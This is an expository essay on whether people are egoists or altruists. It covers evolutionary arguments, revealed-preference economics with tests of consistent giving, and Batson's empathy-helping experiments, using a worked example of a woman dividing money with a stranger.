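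### Parents and the evolution of concern

Sober and Wilson base an argument for altruism on this weakness. In *Unto Others* (1998), they ask what kind of desire natural selection would have given to parents:

1. Human children need care for many years, so natural selection has probably shaped whatever makes parents provide it.
2. Parents provide it because they want their children to do well.
3. This desire could be ultimate, or it could be a means to the parent's own pleasure. Parents could also have both kinds of motive.
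4. Our ancestors could have evolved any of these arrangements, and direct concern would have taken no more energy than hedonism.
5. Parents with an ultimate desire for their children's welfare would look after them more reliably than parents who wanted only pleasure.
6. So natural selection is unlikely to have made parents pure hedonists.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth step. Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, examines this step by describing what each kind of parent needs in order to help her child. An altruistic parent notices that her child needs help, works out the best way to help, and does it. A hedonistic parent also needs a belief that connects helping with her own feelings. In one version Stich describes, she believes that she will feel bad later if she doesn't help. In the other, she already feels bad because her child needs help, and believes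 that helping will end the feeling.

Sober and Wilson concentrate on the parent who already feels bad. She might sometimes know that her child was in trouble without feeling bad about it, and would then have no reason to help. Stich replies that evolution has often relied on links between beliefs and feelings. For example, believing we are in danger makes us afraid, and the fear makes us protect ourselves. An ultimate desire to take protective action would have made the fear unnecessary, but fear evolved anyway.

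The feelings must also be strong enough. A parent has to get more pleasure from seeing her child do well than from eating chocolate ice cream, and Sober and Wilson think this would take some "tricky engineering". But Stich points out that evolution did something similar with fear. Seeing a tiger on the path frightens us much more than the thought of stubbing a toe while running away. The philosopher Edouard Machery notes that altruism raises a similar problem, because an altruistic parent's desire to help her child has to be stronger than most of her other desires.

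Sober and Wilson also argue that a parent with both selfish and altruistic motives has a backup. If each motive produced care nine times in ten, and they failed independently, at least one would produce care 99 times in 100. Stich answers that backups have drawbacks and that evolution often doesn't produce them, as with the heart and liver, of which people have only one each. The two motives wouldn't be fully independent either, because a parent who doesn't notice that her child needs help will act on neither.

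Sober and Wilson's best argument is about learning. Suppose a hedonistic parent gets up every night to comfort her baby and finds that it makes her miserable. If she can learn from experience, she should gradually stop believing that caring for the baby makes her feel better, and then stop wanting to do it. They say that her desire would survive only if she were "trapped by an unalterable illusion". An altruistic parent's desire to care for her baby doesn't depend on any belief about her own feelings, so it can survive her learning that the work makes her miserable.

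Stich finds this argument powerful, but he thinks evolution might have supplied just such an illusion. He uses the term *sub-doxastic states* for belief-like states that hardly change in response to evidence and that people usually can't detect by introspection. The rules of grammar may be an example. A speaker can be completely wrong about the rules she follows without this affecting how she talks. If "I will feel bad unless I help my child" is a state of this kind, a parent will keep it however many bad nights she has. She will be as reliable as an altruist, but she is still a hedonist, because she wants to help only to avoid pain. Stich concludes only that the evolutionary argument leaves open whether parents are hedonists.

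His reply works better for one of his two hedonistic parents than for the other. The parent who already feels bad has a fixed conviction that helping will end the feeling, but she can still learn that other things end it too. She might discover that a drink or a long walk works faster. To make her as reliable as an altruist, evolution would also have had to keep her from learning about such alternatives. The parent who is convinced that she will feel bad unless she helps is more reliable, although she could still neglect the child for a pleasure large enough to outweigh the bad feeling.

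The fourth step is also uncertain. Pleasure and pain may have guided animals long before any of them could want something for another. If so, new pleasures and pains might have evolved more easily, as additions to an existing system, than a new ultimate desire. Sober and Wilson see no reason to think that direct concern for others was harder to evolve, but whether it was would be difficult to check.

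If the argument worked, it would refute egoism, but we wouldn't learn much about Ana from it, because a parent can have an ultimate desire for her child's welfare without having one for a stranger's.

### How egoism and altruism could both be false

People who want revenge want somebody else to suffer. Bishop Butler noticed that this desire is not for the other person's good, but need not be for one's own good either. Hume wrote that people sometimes pursue vengeance "without any regard to interest", and some ruin themselves for it.

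In the model from Ana's example, revenge looks like a negative altruism weight. Suppose Ana can either take 6 dollars and leave the stranger 2, or take 5 and leave him nothing. If her λ is −1, the first option is worth 4 to her and the second is worth 5, so she pays a dollar to make him lose 2. An observer who sees this can conclude that she isn't just after money, but her choice is clearly not altruistic. Ana may have a λ of −1 for someone who has wronged her and 1 for everybody else, so the observer can't assume that her λ is the same for everyone she deals with.

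Other desires don't concern anybody's well-being. Someone may want great works of art to survive or space exploration to continue. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a madman whose ultimate desire is for chimpanzees to hold a tea party in the cathedral. The madman might provide for the party in his will, which would make it hard to argue that he wants to enjoy it. His desire would refute egoism without establishing altruism.

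Duty matters more in practice because it often requires people to help. Immanuel Kant held that an action has true moral worth only if the person does it from duty rather than inclination. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a kind man who has lost all sympathy for others because of his own sorrows. If the man still helps people in distress, but now only because it is his duty, Kant thinks his action has moral worth for the first time. Sen's idea of commitment, which can lead people to act against their own welfare, is related.

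Some philosophers call this altruism. Thomas Schramme uses the word for the capacity to take the moral point of view and act on it, so he would count Kant's man as an altruist. But the man has no ultimate desire for anyone's well-being, so he is not a psychological altruist in the sense used here.

The psychologist Daniel Batson, whose experiments on empathy provide the best-known evidence for altruism, gives motives like this a separate name, *principlism*. Their ultimate goal is to uphold a moral principle, such as fairness or the greatest good of the greatest number. Batson wrote in 2011 that he knew of no clear evidence for or against people having such ultimate goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that he was therefore premature in concluding that people are sometimes altruistic. He has tried to rule out egoistic explanations of helping one by one, but even if he succeeded,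 people might be helping on principle rather than out of altruism.

Ana's rule of sharing is a principle of this kind. An observer could try to detect it with options that set the rule against both people's interests. Suppose Ana and the stranger get 4 dollars each under option P, while under option Q Ana gets 6 and the stranger gets 5. Both get more money under Q, so Ana should choose it whether she is selfish or altruistic. But Q gives her the larger share, which her rule forbids, so she will choose P if she follows it. If nobody is watching, choosing P is good evidence that she cares about equal shares for their own sake. Spite could also explain the choice, but only if her λ were below −2, meaning that she would give up more than 2 dollars to deprive him of one.

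### Customs and habits

Besides moral principles, people follow norms about how to dress, what to eat and whom to greet first. Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich have proposed that people who acquire a norm from their culture develop an ultimate desire to comply with it. Such a desire could make someone help a guest or share food with neighbours, but most desires of this kind are neither egoistic nor altruistic.

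This makes altruism harder to establish, because showing that an act of helping was altruistic would require ruling out every norm that might have led to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that defenders of altruism have even begun this work. Egoists could reply that people follow norms to avoid disapproval or feeling ashamed of themselves. People who acted in secret would avoid disapproval but might still feel ashamed.

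A person who follows a norm should respond to what the norm requires more than to how much anyone benefits. Suppose Ana moves to a country where the person who divides the money customarily keeps the larger share. She may start picking X once she has absorbed this custom if she gave only because custom required it, but if she cares about the stranger, the new custom gives her no reason to stop giving.

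Some helpful acts may have no ultimate desire behind them. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015) describe two systems besides habit that can produce behaviour. The goal-directed system chooses actions for their expected consequences, which is what philosophers usually have in mind when they talk about desires and beliefs. The Pavlovian system produces innate responses that natural selection favoured because they worked for the person's ancestors. An adult who lunges to catch a falling toddler may be responding this way, before thinking about who would benefit.

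The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that egoism is false if people sometimes help others out of habit or an inherited response. This is right if egoism is the claim that people do everything for their own good. But if egoism is only the claim that all *ultimate desires* are for one's own good, an act with no ultimate desire behind it is not a counterexample. Similarly, defenders of altruism can't count an act as altruistic just because it helped someone and brought the helper no benefit, since the helper may have acted from habit or an inherited response.

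### Which motive is stronger?

Most people probably care about both themselves and others. Elliott Sober has suggested that we can still treat egoism and altruism as rivals if we take each as a claim about causal primacy, meaning which kind of preference has more influence on what people do. Kavka's predominant egoism is close to such a claim.

To find out which preference is stronger, we need cases where they conflict. Suppose Ana and the stranger have 4 dollars each, and someone offers to change the amounts. She accepts if her own gain plus λ times his gain is above zero, counting losses as negative gains.

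| Offer | Cares only about herself (λ = 0) | Cares more about herself (λ = 1/2) | Cares more about the stranger (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both get 6 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Ana gets 6, stranger gets 2 | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Ana gets 2, stranger gets 6 | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Both get 2 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

When both people gain or both lose, the observer can't tell from Ana's answer which of these motives is stronger. Only the two middle rows help, and even they don't show whether Ana cares a little about the stranger or not at all. To find that out, the observer has to change the stakes. If Ana would drop to 2 dollars and the stranger would rise to 10, she accepts with a λ of 1/2, because she loses 2 and values his gain of 6 at 3. With a λ of zero she still refuses.

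So it makes little sense to ask which motive is stronger without saying how much each person stands to gain or lose. The table uses equal amounts of money, but a dollar may matter much more to a poor stranger than to Ana.

An offer that costs Ana nothing can also reveal weak concern. Suppose she keeps her 4 dollars and the stranger's amount rises to 6. If λ is zero, she is indifferent and accepts half the time. If λ is 1/2 and the consistency parameter β is 1, she accepts with probability 0.73. One acceptance is weak evidence, but she is nearly seven times as likely to accept five such offers in a row with this much concern for him as with none.

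If Ana might be acting from duty, one of the two middle rows is better evidence of concern than the other. If she follows her rule of sharing, she refuses to take 6 and leave the stranger 2, whatever she feels about him. But the rule doesn't require her to give up 2 dollars so that he can have 6, because she doesn't have the larger share to begin with. If she accepts that offer, she must have some other motive.

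An egoist would add that two interests may only appear to conflict. If Ana gets a warm glow worth 3 dollars from giving up her money, then both she and the stranger gain from the offer that leaves her with 2 dollars, and we can't infer from her acceptance which motive is stronger. So the observer has to count private benefits before deciding that two interests conflict.

People's interests often align in everyday life. In an ordinary sale, the buyer wants the seller to have the money and the seller wants the buyer to have the goods. *What Is Evolutionary Altruism?* (Sober, 1988) uses this example to show that wanting someone else to have a benefit isn't enough for altruism, since each wants it only as a means. Friends and business partners also tend to do well together. If Ana had a λ of 2, she might go for years without having to sacrifice anything, and an observer who took this as a sign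 of selfishness would be wrong. A selfish person with the same friends might look just as generous.

Sometimes either of two motives would be enough on its own to produce a choice. Suppose Ana has a λ of 1 and gets a glow worth 2.50 dollars from giving. In the original choice, Y costs her 2 dollars, and her concern for the stranger adds 3 dollars to its value for her. She would pick Y with either the concern or the glow alone. An observer who removed one motive at a time would see no change in her choice and might wrongly conclude that neither motive mattered.

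The observer could compare the two motives directly by offering Ana two options, both of which let her keep 4 dollars. In the first, the stranger gets 5 dollars, but she forgets giving them to him and so feels no glow. In the second, he gets only 2 dollars, but she remembers giving him 5. The first is worth 9 to her and the second 8.50, so she chooses the first. Her concern for the stranger is slightly stronger here than her desire for the glow.

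### What a choice reveals under each view

Suppose Ana is an altruist who cares only about her own money and the stranger's, and she makes no mistakes. If she picks Y at the original price but not when it would leave her only 1 dollar, her λ is between 2/3 and 5/3. The observer can narrow this range with more offers and use it to predict what she will do at prices she has never faced. This works equally well if she wants the stranger's good as a means to something else, provided that the connection between the two holds in the new situation.

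If she gives from duty, her choices show which acts her rule allows, but not how much she values the stranger's money. Suppose she would give up 50 dollars to get him 3 because her rule required it. An observer who explained this with λ alone would estimate that λ is above 16. That observer would then expect her to pay 10 dollars to get him one dollar in a situation the rule doesn't cover, but she might not want to.

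If Ana is following a custom, the observer can learn a lot from her neighbours' choices. When nearly everybody in her town picks Y and hardly anybody in the next town does, a local norm is a more likely explanation than an unusual number of kind people. If she is acting from habit, the observer needs to look at her past, since she may choose Y only because giving used to benefit her. If her response is inherited, the observer learns even less about what she in particular values, because most people would have responded in much the same way.

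If Ana's motives are mixed, her choice of Y reveals only their combined strength. The observer also has to know what she thought she was choosing. Sober points out that someone who tries to help and fails may still be an altruist, while someone who does good by accident while trying to do harm is not. If Ana mistakenly thought Y would leave the stranger with nothing, her choice may have been spiteful, even though he ended up with 5 dollars.

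## The view that choices are all an observer needs

Many economists would say that the observer doesn't need to know Ana's motives. If her choices follow a regular pattern, an observer can describe it and use it to predict what she will do when the price of giving changes, without settling whether she is kind or vain.

This view goes back to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 set out to rid economics of "the last vestiges of utility analysis". At the time, economists explained purchases by the utility people got from goods, but most thought nobody could measure it. Samuelson wanted to derive the same laws of demand from restrictions on choice alone. He only partly succeeded, as Beck recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024). Hendrik Houthakker completed the derivation in 1950, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices.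 Economists could then use utility again, this time as a summary of what a person chooses.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer stated this view most boldly in "The Case for Mindless Economics", which they wrote in 2005 to oppose the growing use of brain science in economics. Schipper, in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?* (2009), quotes them as writing that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous in the standard approach. Gul and Pesendorfer accept that psychology can inspire a new theory, but they think its psychological origins no longer matter once economists know what it predicts.

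Suppose a psychologist concludes from brain scans that Ana gives out of vanity. If vanity and kindness would lead her to choose differently in some situation, such as when nobody can find out, economists can put her in that situation and see what she chooses. If both motives would lead her to the same choices in every situation, economists lose nothing by ignoring the difference.

Gul and Pesendorfer treat welfare in the same way. If Ana would choose Y over X, they count Y as better for her. They regard other standards, such as measured happiness, as a form of "social activism". One attraction of their approach is what Thoma (2020) calls anti-paternalism, the ideal that economists should not impose their own ideas of what is good for a person.

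### Consistent and inconsistent giving

A utility function can summarise Ana's choices only if they don't contradict one another. Economists check this with the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP.

Suppose Ana gets 12 tokens on Monday to divide with a stranger. Each token is worth 1 dollar to her if she keeps it and 2 dollars to him if she passes it on. On Tuesday she gets 12 more, but each is worth 2 dollars to her or 1 dollar to him. Giving him a dollar costs her 50 cents on Monday and 2 dollars on Tuesday.

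On Monday she keeps ten tokens, so she gets 10 dollars and he gets 4. On Tuesday she keeps only two, so she gets 4 dollars and he gets 10. These choices conflict:

1. On Monday she could have had 7 dollars with 10 for him. She must like 10 and 4 at least as much as that.
2. She likes 7 and 10 better than 4 and 10, because she gets more and he gets the same.
3. On Tuesday she chose 4 and 10 when she could have had 16 dollars with 4 for him. She must like 4 and 10 at least as much as that.
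4. She likes 16 and 4 better than 10 and 4, again because she gets more and he gets the same.
5. So she must like 10 and 4 better than 10 and 4, which is impossible.

If she had taken 6 dollars and given him 12 on Monday, then taken 16 and given him 4 on Tuesday, her choices would be consistent, because neither split was available on the other day. Choosing 8 dollars each on both days would also be consistent.

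A person reveals a preference for A over B if she chose A when B was available, or if a chain of such choices leads from A to B. Under GARP, she then never chooses B when she could have bought A with money to spare. For budgets like Ana's, choices satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced them.

The axiom places no condition on motives. If Ana's warm glow or reputation grows with what the stranger gets, her choices can satisfy the axiom as easily as an altruist's.

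### How consistently people give

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, ran this test on 176 economics students. Each student divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous other student under eight budgets, or eleven in the last session. The budgets ranged from 40 to 100 tokens, and giving the other student a dollar cost between 25 cents and 4 dollars. The experimenters picked one of each student's decisions at random and paid it out.

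Eighteen students broke the axiom, but a tiny change in their choices would have removed the conflict for fourteen of them. Only three had conflicts that would remain unless their budgets shrank by more than 5 percent. Andreoni and Miller therefore count over 98 percent of the students as consistent.

Passing the test is informative because people who choose at random usually fail it. Of 50,000 such people in a simulation, about 78 percent failed on the eight budgets and 95 percent on the eleven. However, a student who always keeps everything can't fail, and 40 of the students did that, so the evidence that people *give* consistently comes from the other 136.

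Some students' choices fitted one of three simple patterns exactly, and Andreoni and Miller sorted the rest by which pattern they came closest to.

| Pattern | Fitted exactly | Fitted exactly or came closest |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 23% | 47% |
| Give both people the same amount | 14% | 30% |
| Give the tokens to whoever gets more from them | 6% | 22% |

The first pattern corresponds to an altruism weight, λ, of zero and the third to a λ of 1. No single λ fits the second. Suppose a student has 40 tokens, each worth 3 points to her and 1 to the other person. To equalise their points, she passes 30 tokens, which makes sense only if λ is at least 3. When the values are reversed, she keeps 30, which makes sense only if λ is at most 1/3. Her choices satisfy GARP, but an observer whose model contains only a constant λ would have to treat some of them as mistakes.

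Andreoni and Miller used a more flexible formula for the students who didn't fit a pattern exactly. With *s* for a student's own payoff and *o* for the other person's, it is

U = [a·s^ρ + (1 − a)·o^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*a* measures selfishness, and ρ measures how willing the student is to let the two payoffs differ. At ρ = 1, the formula gives the same choices as the simple model with λ equal to (1 − a)/a. The estimates were *a* = 0.65 and ρ = −0.35 for the students closest to equal division, and *a* = 0.58 and ρ = 0.67 for those closest to giving tokens to whoever gets more from them.

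Andreoni and Miller conclude that "altruism is rational". They showed that most people's giving is orderly, but not that the students ultimately wanted the other person to do well. The 14 percent who always divided equally may have been following a rule like Ana's.

The 34 students in the last session also made some choices that could reveal jealousy. In one, a student held 10 tokens and the other person held 130, and the student chose how much each token was worth, up to 10 cents. At 10 cents, she got $1 and the other person got $13, while at 6 cents, she got $0.60 and he got $7.80. Eight of the 34 lowered the value at least once, mostly when they were behind. A constant negative λ doesn't explain this well, because anyone spiteful enough to lower the value at all should have lowered it to zero, and only one student ever did.

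### Separating kinds of concern

An envious person can satisfy GARP as well as a kind one, so passing it reveals little about how a person cares about others. *Revealed social preferences* (Dolgopolov and Freer, 2018) gives stricter tests, one for people who dislike inequality and another for people whose benevolence grows as they get richer.

Someone who is *inequality averse* wants more for herself and a smaller gap between herself and the other person. She never gives him more than she keeps, because if she did, keeping a little more would give her more money and narrow the gap. On budgets like Ana's, choices are consistent with inequality aversion exactly when they meet this condition and satisfy GARP, whether inequality is measured as a difference in dollars or in shares.

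*Increasing benevolence* means that a person will pay more to give someone else another dollar when she has more herself. If the price of giving does not rise and she can still afford her earlier choice, the other person should get at least as much as before.

Suppose Ana divides 10 dollars with the stranger, and later 20 dollars, and giving him a dollar always costs her a dollar.

| Ana and stranger, from 10 dollars | Ana and stranger, from 20 dollars | Inequality averse? | Increasingly benevolent? |
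|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 12 and 8 | Passes | Passes |
| 6 and 4 | 17 and 3 | Passes | Fails, because he gets less when she is richer |
| 6 and 4 | 8 and 12 | Fails, because he gets more than she does | Passes |
| 4 and 6 | 17 and 3 | Fails | Fails |

All four rows satisfy GARP, so these tests detect differences that it misses. But a selfish Ana who keeps everything passes both of them. She never gets less than the stranger, and the amount he gets doesn't fall when she has 20 dollars instead of 10, because he gets nothing either way. Passing the first test therefore shows only that her choices are compatible with a dislike of inequality, whereas failing it would rule out that explanation for the choices in question.

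When Dolgopolov and Freer applied their tests to existing experiments, the theory that did best differed between games, and even between groups playing the same game.

Cox, Friedman and Sadiraj (2009), in *Revealed Altruism*, suggest one reason for such variation: people's concern for someone depends on how he has treated them. They measure a person's concern for another by how much of her own income she would give up to raise the other's by a dollar, which is λ in Ana's simple model. In one game they study, a first player has 10 dollars and can send any part of it to a second player. The amount sent is tripled, and the second player can return as much as she likes. Their theory predicts that a generous first player makes the second player more altruistic towards him, and that the effect is weaker if he had no choice about what to send. The data they examined fit the theory.

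An observer can still study this using choices alone, but must record how the options came about as well as what they were. Ana may show different preferences under two identical budgets if the stranger was kind to her before one of them and had no say in the other.

### Choosing what is not best for oneself

Even perfectly consistent choices may be a poor guide to how well a person's life goes. This is the main lesson of Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) for the view that welfare and choice are the same. Sen attacked an assumption that the economist Francis Edgeworth called the first principle of economics, that "every agent is actuated only by self interest". Sen thought a choice may instead be a compromise between several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare may be just one.

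Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment shows that people can choose something that makes them worse off. If Ana picks Y to avoid 3 dollars' worth of distress about the stranger, she acts from sympathy and ends up the equivalent of 1 dollar better off. If she feels no distress but thinks it would be wrong to take the larger share, she acts from commitment and ends up 2 dollars worse off. Anyone who equates welfare with choice must conclude that she gained in both cases.

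Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, notes that sympathy threatens the orthodox theory less than commitment does. An economist can treat the stranger's fate as one more thing that affects Ana's welfare, like the weather. But Peacock also separates sympathy that moves someone to act from sympathy that is only a feeling, and the second kind may not show in choices. If Ana reads about a famine she can do nothing about, she may be miserable without choosing anything differently.

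Economists could reply that "welfare" is a technical term for them and was never meant to measure how Ana feels. This makes their position consistent, but then they can't use "welfare" to tell anybody what is good for her. They could also argue on anti-paternalist grounds that we should respect Ana's decision even if it makes her worse off. That may be right, but it gives no reason to think she gained by choosing Y.

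*"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, goes further and argues that every standard of welfare, including choice, is a moral opinion. If so, Gul and Pesendorfer are social activists as much as the people they criticise.

Schipper imagines a black box that selects x when it could have selected y. By Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, x is better than y for whatever is inside. We then learn that the box contains a machine. Most economists would not want to say that the machine is better off, but they can't exclude it on the basis of its choices, because for any finite set of choices that a human makes, someone could build a machine that looks up the same answers. Some people may think that certain machines do have welfare, but they too would need evidence about how the machines reach their decisions. Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that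 economists decide whose welfare to count before they start, but economists would then be making that decision on grounds other than choice.

### What the chooser believes

Choices also depend on beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued this for over two decades, and his *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) recommends that economists abandon the concept of revealed preference. He thinks its defenders have confused the reasonable demand that economic theories be testable with the unreasonable demand that they never refer to states of mind.

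To illustrate the problem, Beck describes Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi, mistaking it for avocado. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would make bad predictions about her next meal.

The same problem affects estimates of altruism. Suppose Ana thinks the stranger's extra 3 dollars under Y will reach him only with probability *p*. She picks Y if 3pλ is more than 2, which means pλ is above 2/3. If she thinks *p* is 1/2, her choice of Y shows that λ is above 4/3, not just above 2/3. However many times the observer changes the sums of money, he learns only about the product of *p* and λ, so he can't tell whether Ana cares a lot about the stranger but doubts the money will reach him, or cares less but trusts that it will.

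In an experiment, researchers can tell people exactly what their choices will do, as Andreoni and Miller did, and their students had good reason to believe them. Outside the laboratory, an observer could try to learn Ana's beliefs from her other choices. If she will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays 1 dollar when the stranger's money arrives, she presumably thinks the money is more likely than not to arrive. But this inference assumes that she bought the ticket to make money, and not just because she enjoys betting on good news. As Beck points out, we can work out beliefs from behaviour only if we already know something about preferences, so information about one of the two has to come from a source other than behaviour.

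Thoma, in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), accepts part of the objection. She says economists must describe the options as the chooser sees them, so Sam chose what she took to be avocado. Once they do, she argues, they can still treat a preference as only a pattern in choice. The philosopher Francesco Guala had already considered a similar reply and thought it defeated the purpose of the theory, which economists had adopted to avoid psychological concepts. Thoma answers that the theory keeps its main attractions. She may be right, but her defence gives up the claim that choices are all an observer needs, because the observer must also find out what Ana believes.

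Critics also complain that if a preference is only a pattern of choices, it can't explain a choice. "Ana picked Y because she prefers Y" would mean that she picked Y because she picks Y. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can work without citing a cause, by bringing many facts under one description. A λ of 1, for example, could account for dozens of Ana's choices at different prices. This seems a fair answer for the choices we have seen, but it gives us no reason to expect the pattern to continue.

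### From familiar choices to new ones

Thoma and Beck discuss a woman who drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. An observer who watched her only on ordinary days would assign coffee a higher utility than tea. That would fit every choice he had seen, but it would lead him to wrongly expect her to drink coffee before a meeting.

Economists usually predict new choices by fitting a utility function to old ones and finding the new option with the highest utility. This works well when the new situation differs only in ways that the function takes into account. Andreoni and Miller tested this method on other researchers' experiments. Their functions predicted giving at various prices quite well when people again simply divided money with a stranger. They also predicted that between 6 and 22 percent of choices in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each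 player does better by not cooperating, would be cooperative, and 20 percent were.

Andreoni and Miller left out two prominent studies in which a double-blind procedure kept givers anonymous even to the experimenters. People in those studies gave away 9 and 15 percent on average, compared with 23 percent among Andreoni and Miller's students when giving a dollar cost a dollar. A function of only the giver's and recipient's payoffs can't predict this drop, because it doesn't account for who might find out. Andreoni and Miller suggest adding such features to future models, but researchers would first have to observe how people's choices change with them.

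Gul and Pesendorfer's argument about the brain scans has the same gap. A choice made in secret could show whether Ana is vain, as they say, but an observer who has to predict her *first* secret choice doesn't have that evidence yet. What she says about her reasons, or how she reacts to praise, might help him. Noahpinion makes a similar point about finance, where prices alone can't show whether markets swing because investors' attitudes to risk change or because their expectations are irrational. Surveys of investors' expectations might help to decide between these explanations, and might even predict prices. The post adds that psychology had contributed only modestly to economics by 2015 and neuroscience hardly at all, so Gul and Pesendorfer's doubts had some basis in practice.

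More choices would eventually make up for the missing evidence about secrecy, but they might never show what is good for Ana. Suppose a friend, as a present to her, can either give her 2 dollars or give the stranger 3 dollars. She would ask for the second whether she acts from sympathy or from commitment, but it would make her better off only if she acts from sympathy. The friend therefore needs to know her motive if the aim is to make her better off, but not if the aim is just to do what she would choose.

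## What experiments on empathy and helping show

Like the observer with Ana, Daniel Batson and his colleagues put real people, most of them students, in situations where selfish and altruistic motives should lead to different choices. They have done this for more than four decades.

Their experiments are about *empathic concern*, a feeling of sympathy, compassion or tenderness for someone in need. Batson distinguishes it from personal distress, which is feeling upset or alarmed oneself. His *empathy-altruism hypothesis* is that empathic concern gives people an ultimate desire to help the person they feel it for, and if he is right, egoism is false.

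People who feel this concern tend to help more. In a 1990 study by John Dovidio and colleagues, students thought about one of two problems a young woman faced. Those who imagined how she felt were more likely to help her, but only with the problem they had been thinking about. So they hadn't become more helpful in general.

An egoist can accept this and still ask what the students wanted. In-Mind's *Altruism* lists three selfish reasons why concern might lead to helping. People may help to end the unpleasant feeling of concern, to avoid blame or guilt, or to gain praise and pride. Batson agrees that helpers often get these benefits, but he thinks they are by-products, like Ana's good feeling when she sees that the stranger is better off.

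Batson and Shaw explain in *Evidence for Altruism* (1991) that researchers can tell a goal from a by-product by letting people get one without the other. Batson and his colleagues therefore make some people feel more concern than others, then give some participants an easier way than helping to get the supposed selfish benefit. If people with strong concern still help despite having the easier option, that benefit was probably not their goal.

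### Taking shocks for Elaine

In an experiment that Batson and four colleagues published in 1981, 44 women studying introductory psychology watched another student, Elaine, on what they thought was live closed-circuit television. It was a recording, and Elaine was working with the experimenters. She tried to do a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals, and she clearly found them very uncomfortable. After the second trial, she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to mild shocks. An assistant suggested that the student watching might be willing to take her place.

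The experimenters varied how similar Elaine seemed to each student by handing out a questionnaire about values and interests that she had supposedly filled in. For half of the students, her answers were very similar to the ones they had given some weeks before, and for the other half they were very different. Earlier research by Dennis Krebs had found that people react more strongly to the pain of someone similar to them, so Batson expected the first group to feel more concern.

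The experimenters also varied how easily the students could escape. They told some students they could leave if they refused, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials. This produced four groups of 11, and the table shows how many in each agreed to take Elaine's place.

| | Free to leave | Must watch eight more trials |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seems different (low concern) | 2 of 11 (18%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
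| Elaine seems similar (high concern) | 10 of 11 (91%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

When Elaine seemed different from them, most students helped if they would otherwise have to watch her, but left if they were free to go. We would expect this from people who mainly want to stop feeling upset. When she seemed similar to them, nearly all students helped even when they could leave.

Among the students who were free to leave, a gap as large as the one between 2 and 10 would occur about twice in a thousand such experiments if similarity had no effect. The evidence that escape made no difference to the students with high concern is weaker. Ten of them helped when they were free to leave and 9 when they were not, but with groups of 11 the experimenters could easily have missed a real drop of 15 percentage points. However, Batson's group ran five more experiments with the same logic, using two ways of making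 escape easy and two kinds of need. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with strong concern generally went on helping when they could easily leave.

### When helping costs more

Batson and his colleagues planned the one exception to this pattern. In a 1983 study, they told students that the shocks would be at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". These students helped much less when they could leave than when they had to stay, even if they reported a good deal of concern.

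A simple calculation shows that altruists could behave in the same way, even though this result may seem to support egoism. Suppose that watching Elaine through eight more trials is as bad for a student as losing 6 dollars, and that leaving doesn't bother her at all. Taking mild shocks in Elaine's place is as bad as losing 2 dollars, and taking painful ones is as bad as losing 5. If the student cares about Elaine, sparing Elaine the shocks is also worth 3 dollars to her.

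| | Mild shocks, free to leave | Mild shocks, must watch | Painful shocks, free to leave | Painful shocks, must watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only wants to avoid distress | Leaves | Helps | Leaves | Helps |
| Also cares about Elaine | Helps | Helps | Leaves | Helps |

The student who cares about Elaine takes the mild shocks even if she can leave, because sparing Elaine matters more to her (3) than avoiding those shocks (2). She won't take the painful shocks if she can leave, because avoiding them matters more to her (5) than sparing Elaine. If she can't leave, she takes either kind, because taking Elaine's place spares both of them, which is worth 9 to her. The two students differ only when the shocks are mild and they can leave.

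Batson made the shocks stronger on purpose and expected the result. This matters because the hypothesis would be impossible to refute if he could explain every refusal afterwards by saying that the shocks were too painful. Comparing the mild and strong shocks also gives a rough idea of how strong the students' concern for Elaine was. Most of them seem to have valued sparing her more than avoiding mild shocks but less than avoiding strong ones.

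The experimenters decided at random which students would see an Elaine similar to themselves. Among students who were free to leave, this alone raised helping from 18 to 91 percent. Seeing a student meet only one version of Elaine would therefore give an observer a poor idea of how that student would treat the other, so it would be a mistake to assign each student a fixed altruism weight.

People may also avoid feeling concern for someone because they know it would move them to make sacrifices to help. In-Mind cites a 1994 study by Laura Shaw, Batson and Matthew Todd in support of this idea. Suppose Ana crosses the street to avoid a homeless man because she expects to care about him if she gets closer. An observer who doesn't know why she crossed may conclude that she doesn't care about him.

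### Refusing Janet in secret

The students who watched Elaine might have worried about what the experimenter would think of them if they refused. Archer, Gollwitzer and colleagues (1981) had already suggested that expecting to be judged by others influences this kind of helping. Fultz and colleagues (1986), who included Batson, tested this by letting some people refuse in secret.

Students read notes from Janet Arnold, a very lonely first-year student from another state who hoped to find a friend. The experimenters asked some students to imagine how Janet felt about what she had written, and asked the others to be as objective as possible and pay attention to her writing technique. The students then received an unexpected invitation to join a study of long-term relationships, which meant meeting Janet and giving phone interviews about how the friendship developed. Those who agreed said how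 much time they would spend with her over the next month.

In the secret condition, the notes arrived in a sealed envelope and the students believed that nobody else would read them. They filled in their questionnaires anonymously and sealed their answer to the invitation in another envelope, addressed to a professor who apparently knew nothing about Janet's loneliness. According to the invitation, Janet would hear about the study only if they said yes. In the public condition, the experimenter read the notes and collected the questionnaires, and students knew that Janet would find out if they refused.

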